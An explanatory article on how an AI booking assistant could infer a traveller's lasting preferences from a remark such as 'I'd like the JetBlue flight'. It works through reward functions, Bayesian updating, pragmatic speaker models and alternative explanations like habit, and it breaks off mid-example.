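# Learning a traveller's general preferences from a remark about one flight

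## The booking problem and the terms needed to state it

Learning preferences from language is a problem in artificial intelligence research. A person asks a system for one particular thing, and the system must infer what they tend to like from the request, so that it can later choose well without being told what to pick. Flight booking is a convenient case because a few facts describe a flight (carrier, fare, number of stops, times) and people who fly tend to fly again. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) set out the problem this way in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, using the remark "I'd like the JetBlue flight" as their example.

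Suppose a traveller has to get from Kennedy airport in New York to O'Hare in Chicago in early October 2026, and an automated booking assistant finds three flights, with imaginary fares:

| Flight | Fare | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | $300 | 0 |
| Delta | $200 | 0 |
| American | $150 | 1 |

The traveller types "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and the assistant books it. In November the traveller has another meeting in Chicago. The list of flights has changed, and the traveller, who is busy, hasn't said which one to take.

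The assistant could take the October remark literally and keep trying to book JetBlue. That fails in November, because JetBlue will have left the route. Mutzabaugh (2026), in *JetBlue drops 2 cities, 7 routes in pivot to Fort Lauderdale*, reported from a company memo that the airline's flights between Kennedy and O'Hare end on 25 October 2026. An assistant that can only follow the instruction then has no basis for choosing another flight. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call an instruction a "partial policy", meaning that it settles what to do in only some situations. The literal listener in their model picks at random when the named option is missing. With three flights left, it would have a one in three chance of booking the worst.

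A trip home from Fort Lauderdale has the opposite problem. JetBlue plans more than 150 departures a day there this winter, according to the memo Mutzabaugh quotes. A traveller may well find two or three JetBlue flights at different hours and fares, so "the JetBlue flight" would not identify a single one.

The literal rule also ignores price. If JetBlue charges $600 for a trip that Delta sells for $200, the rule books the $600 seat. This failure is worse than an empty search because the assistant gets a definite answer and no sign that anything is wrong. The traveller paid $100 extra for JetBlue in October, but that doesn't imply they would pay $400 extra in November.

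### Scoring a flight

A *context* is the set of options available when the traveller makes a remark or a booking is due. October's three flights are one context and November's list is another. The November flights are an *unseen context* because the traveller has said nothing about them, even though the assistant can see the flights and their fares.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores every option by how much the traveller likes it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers on this problem usually assume that the reward function is a weighted sum. They describe each flight by a few numbers, called features, multiply each feature by a weight, and add the results. The weights are the traveller's *preference weights*, and researchers write the list of them as θ (theta).

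Take a traveller whose weights are +2 if the carrier is JetBlue, −1 for every $100 of fare and −1 for every stop. The October flights then score as follows:

- JetBlue: 2 − 3 − 0 = −1
- Delta: 0 − 2 − 0 = −2
- American: 0 − 1.5 − 1 = −2.5

JetBlue comes out on top, so this traveller asks for JetBlue. (That every score is negative does no harm. Only the order matters for choosing, and someone who dislikes paying will tend to score flights below zero.)

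With these weights, flying JetBlue is worth $200 to the traveller, and the assistant can choose later flights by comparing their scores. JetBlue at $600 scores −4 and Delta at $200 scores −2, so the assistant should book Delta. If both flights are with JetBlue, the carrier adds the same amount to each score, and the choice depends on fare and stops. If there is no JetBlue flight, the other weights still rank the options. A nonstop Delta flight at $260 scores −2.6 and a one-stop American flight at $190 scores −2.9, so the assistant should again book Delta.

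A weighted sum is a crude model of a person's preferences. It can't represent someone who likes JetBlue on short trips and avoids it on long ones, unless the designer adds that combination as a feature. The choice of features also limits what an assistant can learn. Lin and colleagues describe each flight by eight numbers, including carrier and price. A more recent version of the task, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), uses only four: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Because that version has no weight for carrier, an assistant could register a liking for JetBlue only as a preference for whatever fares and hours JetBlue happens to offer.

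### From an instruction to a preference

*Instruction following* is the task of turning a command into the right action in a given situation. For the October remark, the right action is to book the first row of the table. Vaguer remarks, such as "one stop that is short" from the data that Lin and colleagues collected, can take some skill to follow, but the task still ends with the booking. A system could follow a thousand of this traveller's requests perfectly without learning what to do when there is no request.

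*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour, meaning the actions a person takes or asks for, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function. For the October booking, the inverse method searches for preference weights under which choosing JetBlue over two cheaper flights was the best choice.

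Far too many reward functions explain the traveller's choice. If the weights on fare and stops stay at −1 each, JetBlue beats Delta whenever the JetBlue weight is above 1, so 1.1, 4 and 400 all explain the choice. A traveller who doesn't care about carriers but enjoys expensive flights, at +1 for every $100, would also have chosen JetBlue. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour.

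Two reward functions that fit October's choice equally well can disagree about November. Suppose JetBlue did fly the route, at $500 against $200 for Delta. A traveller with a JetBlue weight of 2 scores the JetBlue flight at −3 and the Delta flight at −2, and so prefers Delta. With a JetBlue weight of 4, the scores are −1 and −2, and the traveller prefers JetBlue.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

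Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by using a rule of thumb to select the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. The work on flights mostly keeps all the candidate weights instead and assigns a probability to each.

The probabilities before the evidence comes in are the *prior*, and the probabilities after it are the *posterior*. *Bayes' rule* connects them. For each candidate θ,

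P(θ | remark) = P(remark | θ) × P(θ) / P(remark)

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule multiplies the prior probability of a candidate by how likely a traveller with those weights would have been to make the remark. Dividing by P(remark), the overall chance of hearing it, makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

An example with two candidates and invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Before October, the assistant gives a 20% chance to the traveller being a JetBlue enthusiast (weight 2) and an 80% chance to the traveller not caring about carriers (weight 0). Faced with the October flights, an enthusiast would say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" 60% of the time, and otherwise might say "the $300 one" or ask for something else. A traveller indifferent to carriers would say it 5% of the time, perhaps because a colleague is on board. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for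 the enthusiast and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the indifferent traveller. These sum to 0.16, so the posterior probability of an enthusiast is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%, up from 20%.

One remark has raised the probability from 20% to 75%. If the traveller makes the same remark about a similar set of flights in December, 75% is the new prior, and the same calculation gives about 97%.

The 60% and the 5% are the weak point. To get such numbers without inventing them, the assistant needs a *speaker model*, which gives the probability that a person with given preferences will say a given thing in a given context.

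### The task

The whole problem now fits in a few symbols. A traveller meets a series of contexts, M₁, M₂ and so on. Each contains some flights, and the symbol for a flight is ξ (the Greek letter xi). The traveller's liking for a flight is

r_θ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θ₈φ₈(ξ)

where φ₁(ξ) is the flight's first feature, θ₁ the weight on it, and so on through all eight. This is the same sum as in the October example, with more columns. In some of the contexts the traveller makes a remark, uᵢ. The assistant can see every context and every remark, but never θ. Its goal is to choose the flight with the highest r_θ in the contexts where there is no remark.

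All the contexts share one reward function. Without that assumption, nothing learned from the October booking would apply to the November one. The assumption is strong, since the same person may want very different things from a business trip and a holiday.

After each remark the assistant updates its posterior:

p(θ | u₁…uᵢ, M₁…Mᵢ) ∝ p(uᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) × p(θ | u₁…uᵢ₋₁, M₁…Mᵢ₋₁)

This is Bayes' rule again. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and stands in for the final division. The last factor is the posterior from all the earlier remarks, which now serves as the prior. The context Mᵢ appears in the formula because asking for JetBlue when it is the most expensive flight on the list is different evidence from asking for it when it is the cheapest. Lin and colleagues write the middle factor as the posterior from the latest remark alone, which is equivalent because their prior is flat, i.e. it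 treats all weights as equally likely at the outset. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each remark depends only on the traveller's preferences and the flights on offer, not on earlier remarks, which is untrue of a remark like "same again".

The assistant doesn't have to recover θ exactly. Doubling every weight doesn't change any choice, and many smaller errors never change which flight ranks first.

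The general problem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of situations in which each action changes what is possible next, so choosing well requires planning ahead. A robot crossing a house faces this kind of situation. The booking assistant in this simplified version doesn't need to plan ahead, because the round ends when it picks a flight and the next list of flights doesn't depend on the pick. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a *contextual bandit*, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Sumers and colleagues point out in *How to talk so AI will learn* that the simplification separates learning a reward function from planning how to maximize it. Once the assistant has estimated the weights, it only has to score the flights and pick the one with the highest score.

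### Earlier systems

Robotics researchers encountered the problem with literal instructions well before the JetBlue example was written. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) objected that existing systems turned an English command into a fixed sequence of robot actions, which often suits only one situation. Their own system learned from demonstrations of people's commands being carried out, and turned each command into a reward function. The robot could then work out how to earn the reward in a new place, and the team also transferred the learned model to a robot with a different set of actions.

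*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) did something similar in simulated houses, but used a neural network instead of the hand-designed symbolic rewards that MacGlashan and colleagues had needed. The paper's example is the command "go to the fruit bowl". The movements required are different in every house, but the reward function could be little more than a detector for fruit bowls in the robot's camera image, which carries over from one house to the next. The network learned from commands paired with demonstrations, ten for each task. In houses it had not seen, the learned rewards led to better behaviour than a network trained to map commands directly to movements.

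But in both systems the reward function describes the goal of a command, not the speaker's general preferences. "Go to the fruit bowl" gives the robot a destination without showing whether the speaker likes fruit. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) did try to infer a person's general preferences from free-form wording. In its game, one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, while another, who knew what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages such as "I think Yellow is bad". The program estimated how positive each message was and which features it concerned, then fitted preference weights to these estimates. But the players sending messages were deliberately teaching, whereas a traveller who asks for the JetBlue flight is mostly trying to book a flight.

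Lin and colleagues set out to fill that gap. Earlier systems for following commands had mapped language to actions, or language to actions and then actions to rewards, so they learned about a person's preferences only through the action. Lin and colleagues proposed learning from the wording as well, reasoning that a traveller who says "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one reveals something about their preferences that the booking alone does not.

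## What a remark about one flight is evidence of

The October remark gave the assistant evidence of the traveller's preferences through the flight the traveller picked, the two they passed over, and the wording, which mentioned the airline but not the price. A different list of flights can make any of this evidence stronger or weaker.

The JetBlue flight alone fits too many sets of preference weights, but comparing it with the Delta flight narrows them down. The Delta flight was also nonstop and $100 cheaper, so a wish to avoid stops can't explain why the traveller preferred JetBlue. The remaining possible explanations are the airline, a taste for high fares, and anything missing from the table, such as the departure time.

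### The flights passed over

We can calculate how much the alternatives matter for the JetBlue enthusiast and the indifferent traveller from the Bayes' rule example. Suppose both also have weights of −1 on fare and stops, and each usually picks the flight with the highest score but sometimes doesn't, because of something the assistant can't see. The *logit* rule, a standard tool in economics, expresses this by making the chance of picking a flight proportional to e^score, where e is about 2.718. The last column below gives the probability that a traveller who books JetBlue is an enthusiast, if the assistant put that probability at 20% before the booking.

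| Flights on offer | Enthusiast picks JetBlue | Indifferent traveller picks JetBlue | Probability of an enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October's list: JetBlue $300, Delta $200, American $150 with a stop | 62.9% | 18.6% | 46% |
| The same, but JetBlue costs $500 | 18.6% | 3.0% | 61% |
| JetBlue $150, Delta $300, American $300 with a stop | 96.0% | 76.6% | 24% |
| JetBlue only | 100% | 100% | 20% |

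The traveller books JetBlue in every row, but the booking supports anything from a strong suspicion that they prefer JetBlue to no conclusion at all. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the chance that a JetBlue enthusiast would make the booking and the chance that anyone else would. At $500, few enthusiasts would book JetBlue, but hardly anyone else would, so a booking is good evidence of a preference. At $150, almost everybody would book it, so a booking is weak evidence. When JetBlue is the only flight, the ratio is 1 and the booking is no evidence of a preference.

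The same arithmetic can also mislead when a list includes duplicates. Airlines often sell seats on each other's planes, so one Delta flight may appear twice, under two flight numbers. The logit rule counts the copy as another flight that the traveller turned down, so the 46% in the first row rises to 51% although the traveller has rejected nothing new. An assistant should merge such duplicates before it draws any conclusion. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) discusses the classic version of this problem, in which a commuter can drive or take a bus, and somebody paints half the buses a different colour.

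The main question was whether people themselves infer preferences this way. In the first of three experiments, 85 undergraduates ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. For about half the students, the items were candies, and the chooser had taken one bag out of several. These students ranked choosing a single piece of X over four other single pieces as the strongest evidence. Choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one piece ranked far lower, since the chooser may simply have wanted more candy.

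Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with a model that combined the logit rule with Bayes' rule, as in the table. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. They also tried a version that ranked choices only by how probable they were for somebody who liked X best. Its correlation with the students' rankings was −0.51. Under that version, a JetBlue booking would be the strongest evidence of a preference for JetBlue when there is no other flight, because everyone who liked JetBlue best would book it.

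The remaining students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks. The model's correlation fell to 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another. A formula fitted to two features of each choice, such as how many shocks the chooser had accepted, predicted the average ranking better than the model did. Fares and stops are more like the shocks than the candies, so a booking assistant that reasons by the logit rule may draw conclusions that a human travel agent would not.

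In their second experiment, 160 people compared pairs of choices. In one comparison, one person had chosen candies X and A together over two other pairs of candies, and another had chosen X alone over two other single candies. The first person had given up more, but the second had only X as a reason for the choice. Participants judged that the second person liked X more, as the model had predicted. Similarly, a JetBlue booking is weaker evidence that a traveller likes the airline if JetBlue is also the only nonstop flight than if the flight has no other advantage.

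Even small children take the alternatives into account. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied a similar model to several earlier studies. In one of them, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, then picked the toy they thought it liked. They did this twice, with different toys. On average, they picked the kind the squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box held only that kind, 1.29 times when half the toys were that kind, and 1.67 times when only 18% were. A squirrel with no preference would draw five red discs in a row from the half-and-half box about 3% of the time, and from the 18% box about once in 5,300 tries.

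Repeated choices add another kind of information. In another experiment that Lucas and colleagues describe, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of the children concluded that it preferred A. More bookings make an assistant surer that a preference exists, and consistent bookings suggest that it is strong. In the third experiment by Jern and colleagues, 30 adults also judged that making the same choice again pointed to a stronger preference. If people always chose their favourite, the second choice would be certain after the first and would add no evidence.

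After a single booking, though, most of what the assistant believes about fares and stops still comes from its prior. Lucas and colleagues think infants are in the same position. They cite a study in which an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand for food. Fourteen-month-olds offered broccoli 12.5% of the time, and 18-month-olds 69%. The younger children's mistake may be sensible, because in simulations a learner that had seen few choices did best to assume that everybody likes the same things. It needed to see many more choices before individual differences became the better explanation. An assistant that has heard one remark should likewise rely on what travellers in general want, and most travellers want to pay less.

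### The words chosen

The calculation so far uses only the traveller's booking, which they could have made without saying anything. The booking alone raises the probability of an enthusiast to 46%, and in the earlier example the wording raises it further, to 75%. That example assumed that an enthusiast makes the remark 60% of the time and an indifferent traveller 5% of the time. An enthusiast books JetBlue 62.9% of the time, so they must call it "the JetBlue flight" in about 95% of those cases to reach 60%. An indifferent traveller books it 18.6% of the time, so they need to use those words in only about 27% of those cases to reach 5%, and would otherwise say something like "the $300 one".

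The 27% depends on what else the traveller could easily have said. Suppose that all three flights are nonstop, leave between 9:05 and 9:20 and cost between $209 and $214. The airline is then the easiest way to say which flight you want, and even a traveller who is indifferent to airlines will probably use it. If the indifferent traveller also says "JetBlue" 95% of the time, the wording adds no evidence and the probability stays the same as it was after the booking.

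But if one flight leaves in the morning and the others at night, "the morning flight" is as short as "the JetBlue flight" and identifies the same plane. A traveller who names the airline has then chosen one label over another, much as they chose one flight over the others, and this may suggest that the airline matters to them. A redundant word can suggest the same thing. If only one flight is nonstop and the traveller asks for "the nonstop JetBlue", they didn't need to name the airline. This is only a hint, since people often use more words than they need.

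The remarks Lin and colleagues collected vary widely in how much they reveal about a traveller's general preferences. "i like the flight that is $64" does little more than identify a flight, while "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" would be informative whatever flights were on the list. Many remarks lie in between, and they leave how to interpret one of these as an open problem. A traveller who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may like the flight for another reason and mention JetBlue only to identify it.

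The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners get more from a remark than its literal meaning. In the 1970s he argued that conversation is cooperative, with people expecting one another to say as much as the purpose requires and to stay relevant. A listener can therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Sumers and colleagues, in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. That would be literally true even if she ate them all, but "all" would then have been more precise and no harder to say, so her listener concludes that some are left.

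The *Rational Speech Acts* framework turns this reasoning into a calculation. It starts with a listener who takes words literally. It then adds a speaker who tends to choose the words that would best help that literal listener. Finally, a *pragmatic* listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from the words what such a speaker had in mind.

On the Fort Lauderdale trip, "the JetBlue flight" might fit several flights. Suppose the list has a nonstop JetBlue flight, a one-stop JetBlue flight and a nonstop Delta flight, and the traveller may describe a flight only by its airline or by its number of stops.

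1. On hearing "JetBlue", the literal listener gives each JetBlue flight a probability of 1/2.
2. A speaker who wants the nonstop JetBlue flight can say "JetBlue" or "nonstop". Each word fits two flights, so the speaker uses each half the time. A speaker who wants the one-stop flight can say "JetBlue", which fits two flights, or "one-stop", which fits only one. "One-stop" is twice as helpful, so this speaker says it 2/3 of the time and "JetBlue" 1/3 of the time.
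3. The pragmatic listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the nonstop flight a probability of 60%.

The pragmatic listener leans towards the nonstop flight only because a traveller who wanted the other flight could have used a better word than "JetBlue", which doesn't itself refer to stops.

Applied like this, the framework works out which flight the traveller means. Lin and colleagues observe that most research with it stops there, because the experiments are usually one-off games in which the listener only has to find the right object. An assistant that will book again in November also needs to know what the traveller likes, and it can apply the same backwards reasoning to preference weights instead of flights. The result depends on whether the speaker is trying only to get today's flight or also to help with later ones.

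### Speaking with later bookings in mind

A traveller who expects the assistant to book alone next month has a reason to say something now that will help it then. "The $300 one" identifies the right flight this time but doesn't help with the next booking. "The JetBlue flight" takes no more effort to say and also suggests which airline the traveller prefers. Lin and colleagues build on the idea that people who deal with the same listener repeatedly tend to choose words that will still be informative next time.

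Sumers and colleagues worked the idea out in *How to talk so AI will learn*, with mushrooms instead of flights. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and both affect how good it is to eat. A guide who knows the values can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. The guide's aim depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the advice:

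value of a remark = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later choices

When the horizon H is 1, only the mushrooms in view matter, but when H is 4, later choices carry three quarters of the weight. In simulations, an instruction was at least as good as any description for a single choice, but descriptions were better over longer horizons. For one set of mushrooms, the ideal advice at a long horizon was about green ones, even though none were in sight, because being green mattered most everywhere else.

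The team then tested whether people talk this way. They recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from a menu. Each tourist would visit a patch of mushrooms that the participant could see, then zero, one or three patches that nobody could see yet. Participants favoured instructions when the visible patch was the only one and descriptions when more patches would follow. All but three participants used both.

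Sumers and colleagues also measured how much different listeners could learn from the 2,772 pieces of advice. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points per future patch. A pragmatic listener that estimated the horizon from the type of remark, treating an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking of the present, earned 0.94. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from instructions. This is encouraging for a booking assistant, because it mostly hears instructions, and a literal reading of them provides little information about later trips.

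But these participants knew the values, were told to be helpful and could see how many patches were coming. A traveller between meetings may be thinking only of one flight. Sumers and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting it is safer to assume a person isn't trying to teach. In their terms, "I'd like the JetBlue flight" resembles both an instruction, because it asks for one particular thing, and a description, because it singles out a feature. Its form is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the traveller was thinking.

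In the robot game in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, an earlier study by Sumers and colleagues, people could write whatever they liked. When 104 pairs played ten rounds each, 63% of the rounds contained praise or criticism of what the learner had just done, and 34% contained descriptions of what was valuable. Only 6% contained statements of what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". These statements are the closest in the game to a request for a particular flight, and they were the least useful for learning. The best program scored 58.2% of the possible points on new levels when it learned from descriptions alone, and 31.7% when it learned from these statements alone. They referred to a whole corner of the screen with five objects in it, so they did not show which feature made that corner better, just as a booking does not show which feature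 of the flight attracted the traveller.

That program did better because of two rules based on Grice. If a message mentioned a feature without praising or criticizing it, as in "pink circles", the program counted this as praise. If a message left a feature out, the program lowered its estimate of that feature's value, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. With 148 new participants divided among three programs, this one averaged 42.8% of the maximum score. The same program without the two rules reached 34.7%, and human learners, who also saw their scores, had reached 44.3%.

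The rule about mentions fits the JetBlue remark well, since the traveller only named JetBlue and never said it was good. The rule about omissions is riskier, because a traveller who doesn't mention the fare may care about it a great deal and have decided that JetBlue was worth $100 more this time. Lin and colleagues likewise note that the traveller in their own example may still prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights.

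### From one booking to a lasting preference

All these models assume that a stable preference exists. Lucas and colleagues list stability over time among the assumptions they attribute to children. The experiments show that people make this assumption, but not that it holds for the traveller who asked for JetBlue. Several other explanations fit the October booking just as well.

The traveller may have preferred the JetBlue flight for its departure time. If they had a meeting at noon and only JetBlue's flight would get them there in time, the airline didn't matter. This is the easiest alternative explanation to account for, because the list of flights includes departure times and the assistant can weight them separately. A later trip on which Delta has the convenient departure would separate the two explanations, since a traveller who chooses by time will switch airlines. The assistant may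 still not know about the meeting, so a preference for 8 a.m. in October may be weak evidence of what the traveller will want in November, when the meeting is at four.

The traveller's employer may have a contract with JetBlue and refuse to pay for any other airline. If so, the traveller was never free to take the Delta or American flights on the list. The true context was the last row of the table, with JetBlue alone, and the booking is no evidence of what the traveller likes. A holiday that the traveller pays for would show the difference between the employer's policy and the traveller's own taste. The policy is still an excellent guide to the next business trip, better than most tastes, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a holiday.

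A mistaken belief could also be responsible. Evans (2015) warns in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that methods which treat people's choices as roughly optimal go wrong when people have false beliefs. The traveller may have thought that the Delta flight had a stop, or never scrolled down far enough to see it. An assistant can easily test this by pointing out the cheaper nonstop flight and seeing whether the traveller switches. If the mistake isn't corrected, the traveller will keep making bookings that they would regret on learning the facts.

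Frequent-flyer status is harder to classify. Suppose the traveller doesn't particularly like JetBlue but has status there that brings free bags and better seats, worth about $200 a trip. While the status lasts, a weight of 2 on JetBlue describes this traveller just as well as it describes an enthusiast, and for a booking next week the assistant doesn't need to know which one it is serving. The difference matters when the status expires or when JetBlue doesn't fly the route. On such a route, the status holder will want an airline where the same points or benefits count, while the enthusiast will want whatever comes closest to JetBlue's seats or service.

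#### Habit

Perhaps the traveller booked JetBlue in October because they had flown JetBlue in September. Economists call it *state dependence* when a past purchase itself makes the next one more likely. This is hard to distinguish from stable taste, because someone who has always liked JetBlue would also book it repeatedly.

The best evidence comes from grocery purchases. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice, where shoppers tend to stay with the brand they bought last. This tendency remained after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste between shoppers, and temporary swings in taste that carry over from one purchase to the next did not explain it. At least part of it was therefore real state dependence, meaning that the last purchase itself affected the next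 one. Of the three explanations they compared for this, the data fitted loyalty, in which buying a brand makes a shopper like it more, but not the cost of searching for alternatives or the need to learn about them. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe loyalty as a bonus for staying with the same product or, equivalently, a psychological cost of switching.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. A researcher's records begin partway through a shopper's life, so earlier purchases have already influenced the first one on record. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular shortcuts for handling this can make the estimate wrong by a factor of up to 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. A new booking assistant has a worse version of this problem, because it may have only one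 remark from a person who has been flying for twenty years.

We can tell habit from taste when something unrelated to the traveller's wishes interrupts their choices, as JetBlue's departure from the Kennedy to O'Hare route does. Suppose one traveller's weight on JetBlue is always 2, while another gives 2 points to whichever airline they flew last, which in September was JetBlue. In October both score the JetBlue flight at −1 and the Delta flight at −2, so both choose JetBlue. In November there is no JetBlue flight, and both take Delta. In January they fly to Fort Lauderdale, with JetBlue at $300 and Delta at $200, both nonstop. The first traveller has the same scores as in October and goes back to JetBlue. The second now gives the 2 points to Delta, which scores 0 against −3 for JetBlue, and stays with Delta.

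Until the interruption, "book JetBlue" is the right prediction for both. Real habits are presumably weaker and slower to change than in this example, and flights differ from margarine in that people buy them less often and pay far more. Still, habit creates a problem that the other explanations don't. If the assistant books JetBlue without being told to, that booking becomes part of the traveller's history and may strengthen the very preference that the assistant believed it had found. (How a stored profile should handle preferences that change is a separate matter.)

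#### Preferences made up on the spot

A deeper objection is that the traveller may have had no preference before looking at the list. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are the best-known proponents of the view that people often construct preferences while choosing. In experiments they published in the early 1970s, people considered two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many chose the bet with the good chance but put a higher price on the other. A single fixed set of weights can't produce both answers. If the same is true of flights, the traveller may give a different answer depending on whether the list is sorted by fare or by departure time.

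The experiments on how people read each other's choices don't settle this. Jern and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that people sometimes value a thing only in comparison with other things that stand out at the time. One version of their model estimated how much the chooser liked item X in itself, and another estimated whether the chooser liked X better than the other items. For the candies, the estimates from both versions correlated with the students' rankings at 0.98.

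The assistant can test directly whether a traveller's preferences are stable by showing similar flights in a different order, or with the total travel time more prominent than the fare, and seeing whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the assistant can treat the weights the traveller gives to fare, time and other features as stable for practical purposes, however the traveller arrived at them. Somebody who has flown to Chicago every month for years has probably settled how much a nonstop flight is worth to them, while somebody who has never had to weigh a 5 a.m. departure against $80 may well be forming a preference on the spot.

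If the traveller's choice changes with how the flights are displayed, the assistant can still predict what they would pick from a given screen by taking the display into account. But when it books a flight without showing them the options, it has to decide which of the possible choices counts as their preference, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle that. It can rely on comparisons that come out the same way on any display. For example, a flight is a worse choice than another if it costs more, takes longer, leaves at a worse hour and is on an airline the traveller has never asked for.

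## Calculating the preference from the remark

If the traveller does have a stable preference, the assistant can calculate it once it has the probability that a traveller with given preference weights would say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" on seeing October's list. The Bayes' rule example used a made-up number for this probability. Lin and colleagues get it from a speaker model in which the traveller may choose words to get the right flight booked today or to let the assistant know what they like.

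### The speaker model

For a remark u about a list of flights M, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

The last factor, the prior, usually doesn't depend on M. It would if the traveller had filtered the list, because a search for nonstop flights is itself a sign of disliking stops.

The other factor is the speaker model:

p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

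Lin and colleagues model the traveller as choosing, with probability α, words that will get them today's flight, and otherwise words that describe their tastes. They call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". They assume that a traveller describing their tastes would use the same words whatever was on the list, so the reward term doesn't contain M.

In the action term, the traveller settles on a flight and then finds words for it:

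p_action(u | θ, M) = Σ p_refer(u | ξ, M) × p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

The sum (Σ) runs over every flight ξ on the list. p_opt is the chance that a traveller with weights θ wants that flight, and p_refer is the chance that they would use these words for it. Summing over the flights accounts for ambiguity. If the Fort Lauderdale list has two JetBlue flights, a traveller who wants either one might say "the JetBlue flight", so both flights add to the total.

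Lin and colleagues calculate p_refer by inverting an instruction-following model, which predicts the flight from the words. The higher the probability that model assigns to a flight given a remark, the more likely a traveller who wants the flight is to make that remark. If two remarks indicate the flight equally well, each gets half the probability.

For p_opt they use the *Boltzmann rule*, which is the logit rule with one extra number, β:

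p_opt(ξ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β × r_θ(ξ))

β is the *rationality parameter*, and it controls how reliably the traveller goes for the flight with the highest score. The JetBlue enthusiast scored October's flights at −1, −2 and −2.5. At β = 0 the scores make no difference and the enthusiast picks JetBlue a third of the time. At β = 1, the value behind the earlier calculations, it is 62.9%, and at β = 3 it is 94%. In the limit β = ∞ the traveller always wants the best flight. Lin and colleagues use this limit, since the people in their data mostly did ask for the best one.

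Setting α = 1 removes the reward term and leaves the action-only model, in which the words matter only because they identify a flight. The earlier systems that turned commands into actions, and actions into rewards, in effect assumed this. Setting α = 0 leaves the reward-only model, which ignores the flights on offer. Values between 0 and 1 give a combined model.

### One remark worked through

Simplifying October's list makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand. The simplified list leaves out stops and rescales the fares so that the cheapest is 0 and the most expensive is 1, with Delta's fare moved to 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

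| Flight | JetBlue | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A (JetBlue) | 1 | 1 |
| B (American) | 0 | 0 |
| C (Delta) | 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant considers four kinds of traveller, all equally likely at first, and three possible remarks. The last three columns give the reward term, which is how likely each traveller is to make each remark when describing their tastes.

| Traveller | Weights (JetBlue, price) | Scores for A, B, C | "JetBlue" | "expensive" | "cheap" |
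|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue fan | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Big spender | (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bargain hunter | (0, −1) | −1, 0, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Thrifty fan | (1, −0.5) | 0.5, 0, −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The traveller says "JetBlue". With β = ∞, everyone except the bargain hunter wants flight A. Flight A is the only JetBlue flight and the most expensive one, so "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify it equally well and each has an action probability of 0.5. The bargain hunter wants flight B and would call it "cheap", so the action probability of "JetBlue" is 0 for them.

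With α = 0.5, the speaker model averages the action and reward probabilities:

- JetBlue fan: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65
- Big spender: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
- Bargain hunter: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Thrifty fan: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

These add up to 1.55. The prior is equal for all four travellers, so dividing each number by 1.55 gives the posterior. The last two columns below show the mean weights, which average the four travellers' weights in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

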